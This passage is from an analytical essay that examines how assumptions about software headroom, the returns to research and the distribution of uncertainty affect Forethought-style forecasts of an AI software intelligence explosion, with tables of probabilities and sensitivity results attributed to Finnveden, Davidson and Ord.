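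A forecaster who isn't sure how much the entries overlap can add the overlap to the list as a negative entry. If the deduction is between 0 and 1.5 OOMs, its centre of 0.75 lowers the centre of the total from 9 to 8.25. The uncertainty in the deduction also widens the total's range slightly, so in the independent case the total runs from 5.7 to 10.8 OOMs. If the gains were complements, the forecaster would instead add a positive entry, which would raise the centre.

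### Adding the gap between AI and the brain

Davidson and Houlden then add the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain, which makes the total headroom 6 to 16 OOMs. Each run of their simulation draws a value for every uncertain input. It draws headroom uniformly from the full range, which gives a 20% chance of more than 14 OOMs.

If the two stages were independent and each uniformly distributed, the chance of a total above 14 would be only about 8%, because both stages would have to be near the top of their ranges. Totals around the middle would be more likely because more combinations produce them.

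| Total headroom | Uniform from 6 to 16 | Two independent uniform stages |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 OOMs | 20% | 8% |
| More than 10 OOMs | 60% | 67% |
| More than 14 OOMs | 20% | 8% |

Two fully correlated uniform stages would give exactly the uniform distribution from 6 to 16. Full correlation means that if the first stage is a quarter of the way up its range, for example, the second is too. Davidson and Houlden give no reason to expect the stages to be fully correlated.

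There is reason to expect errors in the two stages to partly cancel instead. Part of the uncertainty in the first stage comes from the brain's computing power. If a human lifetime uses 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24, ASARA is one OOM closer to the brain than estimated. But if the best possible software stays the same, the brain is one OOM further below it. These errors cancel because the brain's position doesn't affect the distance from ASARA to the limits. If the stages were uniform and moved in perfectly opposite directions, the total would always be between 10 and 12 OOMs. Uncertainty about ASARA's training compute doesn't cancel, so the true range should be wider.

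Forethought's note on physical limits starts from 12 OOMs, the midpoint of its software range of 9 to 15, and adds about 6 for better chip technology to get 18. Using Earth-based energy to produce more chips adds another 5, for a total of 23. Adding midpoints in OOMs is a sound way to get a central estimate. But if Davidson and Houlden had left their high estimate at 14, the software midpoint would have been 14 instead of 12, and each later total would have been 100 times as large.

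### Why the mean is so much larger than the median

If headroom is uniformly distributed from 6 to 16 OOMs, its median is 11, so there is an even chance that software can improve by a factor of more than 10^11. The ordinary average of the multiplier is about 4 × 10^14, or 14.6 OOMs. The largest values dominate this average because a multiplier of 10^16 contributes as much as 100,000 multipliers of 10^11.

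Half of the average comes from the top 3% of the distribution, and 90% comes from the top tenth, which runs from 15 to 16 OOMs. The true multiplier has only a 14% chance of exceeding the average. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the headroom to expect, and it depends almost entirely on the forecaster's choice of upper limit.

| Distribution of total headroom | Median | Average multiplier, in OOMs |
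|---|---|---|
| Two independent uniform stages | 11 | 13.9 |
| Uniform from 6 to 16 | 11 | 14.6 |
| Uniform from 6 to 22 | 14 | 20.4 |

Forecasters of AI progress usually want the median, or an average taken in OOMs. If each OOM gives a year of progress, 16 OOMs gives only five more years than 11 OOMs, even though the multiplier is 100,000 times as large. The average multiplier would matter only for an outcome that grew in direct proportion to efficiency.

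### How headroom enters the forecast

Forethought's simulation uses headroom to determine how quickly the returns to research decline. The returns, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next one by a factor of:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

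Here p measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. At the median p of 0.3, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before when r is 2, 23% more when r is 0.5, and 6.5 times as long when r is 0.1. Software progress therefore becomes very slow well before it reaches the limit.

Because r falls steadily from its starting value, r₀, to zero at the limit, an r₀ above 1 means that r reaches 1 after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the headroom. At the median r₀ of 1.2, this fraction is one sixth, so with 11 OOMs of headroom, progress begins to slow after only 1.8 OOMs.

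| Starting value of r | Share of headroom covered when progress begins to slow | Share covered when the pace is back to its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.9 | 47% | 77% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 88% |
| 3.6 | 72% | 97% |

Extra headroom therefore makes little difference if r starts near 1. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the pace of progress peaks at about 16% above its initial level if the headroom is 11 OOMs, and about 24% above it if the headroom is 16. With r at 2.4, the pace increases about 8 times in the first case and nearly 20 times in the second. (These figures follow the simulation's conversion of each year of headroom into four doublings.)

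More recent evidence supports values of r in the lower half of this table. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r doesn't stay at these levels, and how long it remains above 1 depends on the headroom.

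### What changes when headroom changes

The simulation gives a 57% chance that a software explosion would compress at least three years of progress into one, and an 18% chance that it would compress at least ten. In the discussion of Forethought's paper, Finnveden changed the inputs to see which ones most affect these probabilities.

Headroom has little effect on the probability of fitting three years of progress into one. Three years of progress requires 3 OOMs, and the simulation always allows at least 6. The limit still matters a little because r begins to fall immediately, but Finnveden found that it lowers the probability by only 5 to 10%. The initial speed-up from ASARA matters more. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent progress, so software alone must improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one, and their median initial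 speed-up is 8x.

Ten years of progress is different, because the limit may be less than 10 OOMs away. Finnveden's results, together with Davidson's rerun, separate the effects:

| Change to the model | Chance of at least ten years' progress in one |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| No limit to software | About 60% |
| r always starts at 3.6 | About 60% |
| r stays constant until software reaches the limit | 33% |
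| Upper estimate for gains over the brain raised from 10 to 16 OOMs | About 10 points higher |

The first 60% is close to the 58% chance that r starts above 1. The second 60% matches the chance that headroom exceeds 10 OOMs. If the explosion needs both conditions, the chance is 0.58 × 0.6, or 35%, which is close to the 33% for a constant r. The remaining drop to 18% comes from r falling before software reaches the limit.

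Davidson's rerun raised the top of the total range from 16 to 22 OOMs. It barely changed the chance of three years' progress in one year, but it raised the chance of more than 15 years' progress in four months from about zero to about 10%.

The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises by about 10 percentage points, as Finnveden's reasoning predicts. Raising the top of the range to 22 OOMs increases the chance of more than 10 OOMs of headroom from 60% to 75%. Multiplying the extra 15 points by the 58% chance that r starts above 1 gives about 9 points.

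By the same shortcut, correcting for overlap would change this forecast very little. With the duplicates removed, the list of gains runs from 3 to 12 OOMs, and the total headroom from 5 to 18. A uniform distribution over that total range gives a 62% chance of more than 10 OOMs, compared with 60% for the published range. Sampling the published stages independently gives 67%, which would raise the forecast by about 4 points. These choices matter much more for forecasts of extremely large explosions. Davidson and Houlden say that 30 years' progress in one would require either 30 OOMs of headroom or a major change of paradigm, and even the full list, duplicates included, allows at most 20.

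The rerun leaves out one effect of greater headroom, which is that it would raise Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r. They start from an r of 1.7, assume that the limits are about 10 OOMs away and conclude that r falls by 0.17 for each OOM of progress. They then subtract about 0.5 for 3 OOMs of progress before ASARA to get their median of 1.2. If the limits were 16 OOMs away, the same reasoning would subtract only 0.3 and give a median of 1.4. In the simulation, the draw for headroom doesn't affect the draw for r. If it did, an overestimate of headroom would exaggerate the explosion both directly and by raising r.

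The simulation variant that starts before ASARA does raise both. With 9 to 19 OOMs of headroom and a median r of 1.7, it gives a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year. This variant also makes AI's contribution to research grow gradually, so the increase can't be attributed to headroom alone.

### The shape of the slowdown

Finnveden's results suggest that how returns decline matters at least as much as the upper estimate of headroom. Keeping r constant until the limit raises the chance of ten years' progress by about 15 percentage points, while adding 6 OOMs to the upper estimate raises it by about 10.

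Davidson replied that r might fall faster than the model assumes. If r starts at 4 and the limits are 15 OOMs away, progress in the model accelerates for more than 11 OOMs, but r might well fall below 1 after only a few. A high r today is weak evidence about its value many OOMs later. Davidson and Houlden also allow that returns might instead stay near their present level until software is within an OOM of the limits.

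*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives reasons why an explosion might level off early. The best possible neural network could be much worse than the best possible algorithm. AI systems might lack the data to learn some skills, or the first system in the chain might have flaws that prevent its successors from getting very far. The seven gains describe how good software could become, so they don't rule out any of these earlier limits.

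If several limits apply, the nearest one stops progress. Suppose there are two independent limits, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 16 OOMs away. The median distance to each is 11 OOMs, but the median distance to the nearer one is 8.9. The chance that both are more than 10 OOMs away is 36%. Adding in quadrature would give the wrong answer because total headroom depends on the smaller distance, not on the sum.

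Ord also thinks the feedback loop probably has a minimum duration, since each round of improvement takes some time. Software could then keep growing exponentially, but its growth rate would stop rising. For example, if each round took at least a month and improved software threefold, software could improve by at most about 6 OOMs in a year. The explosion would then last longer if the limits were 16 OOMs away rather than 10, but the cap on its first year of progress would be the same.
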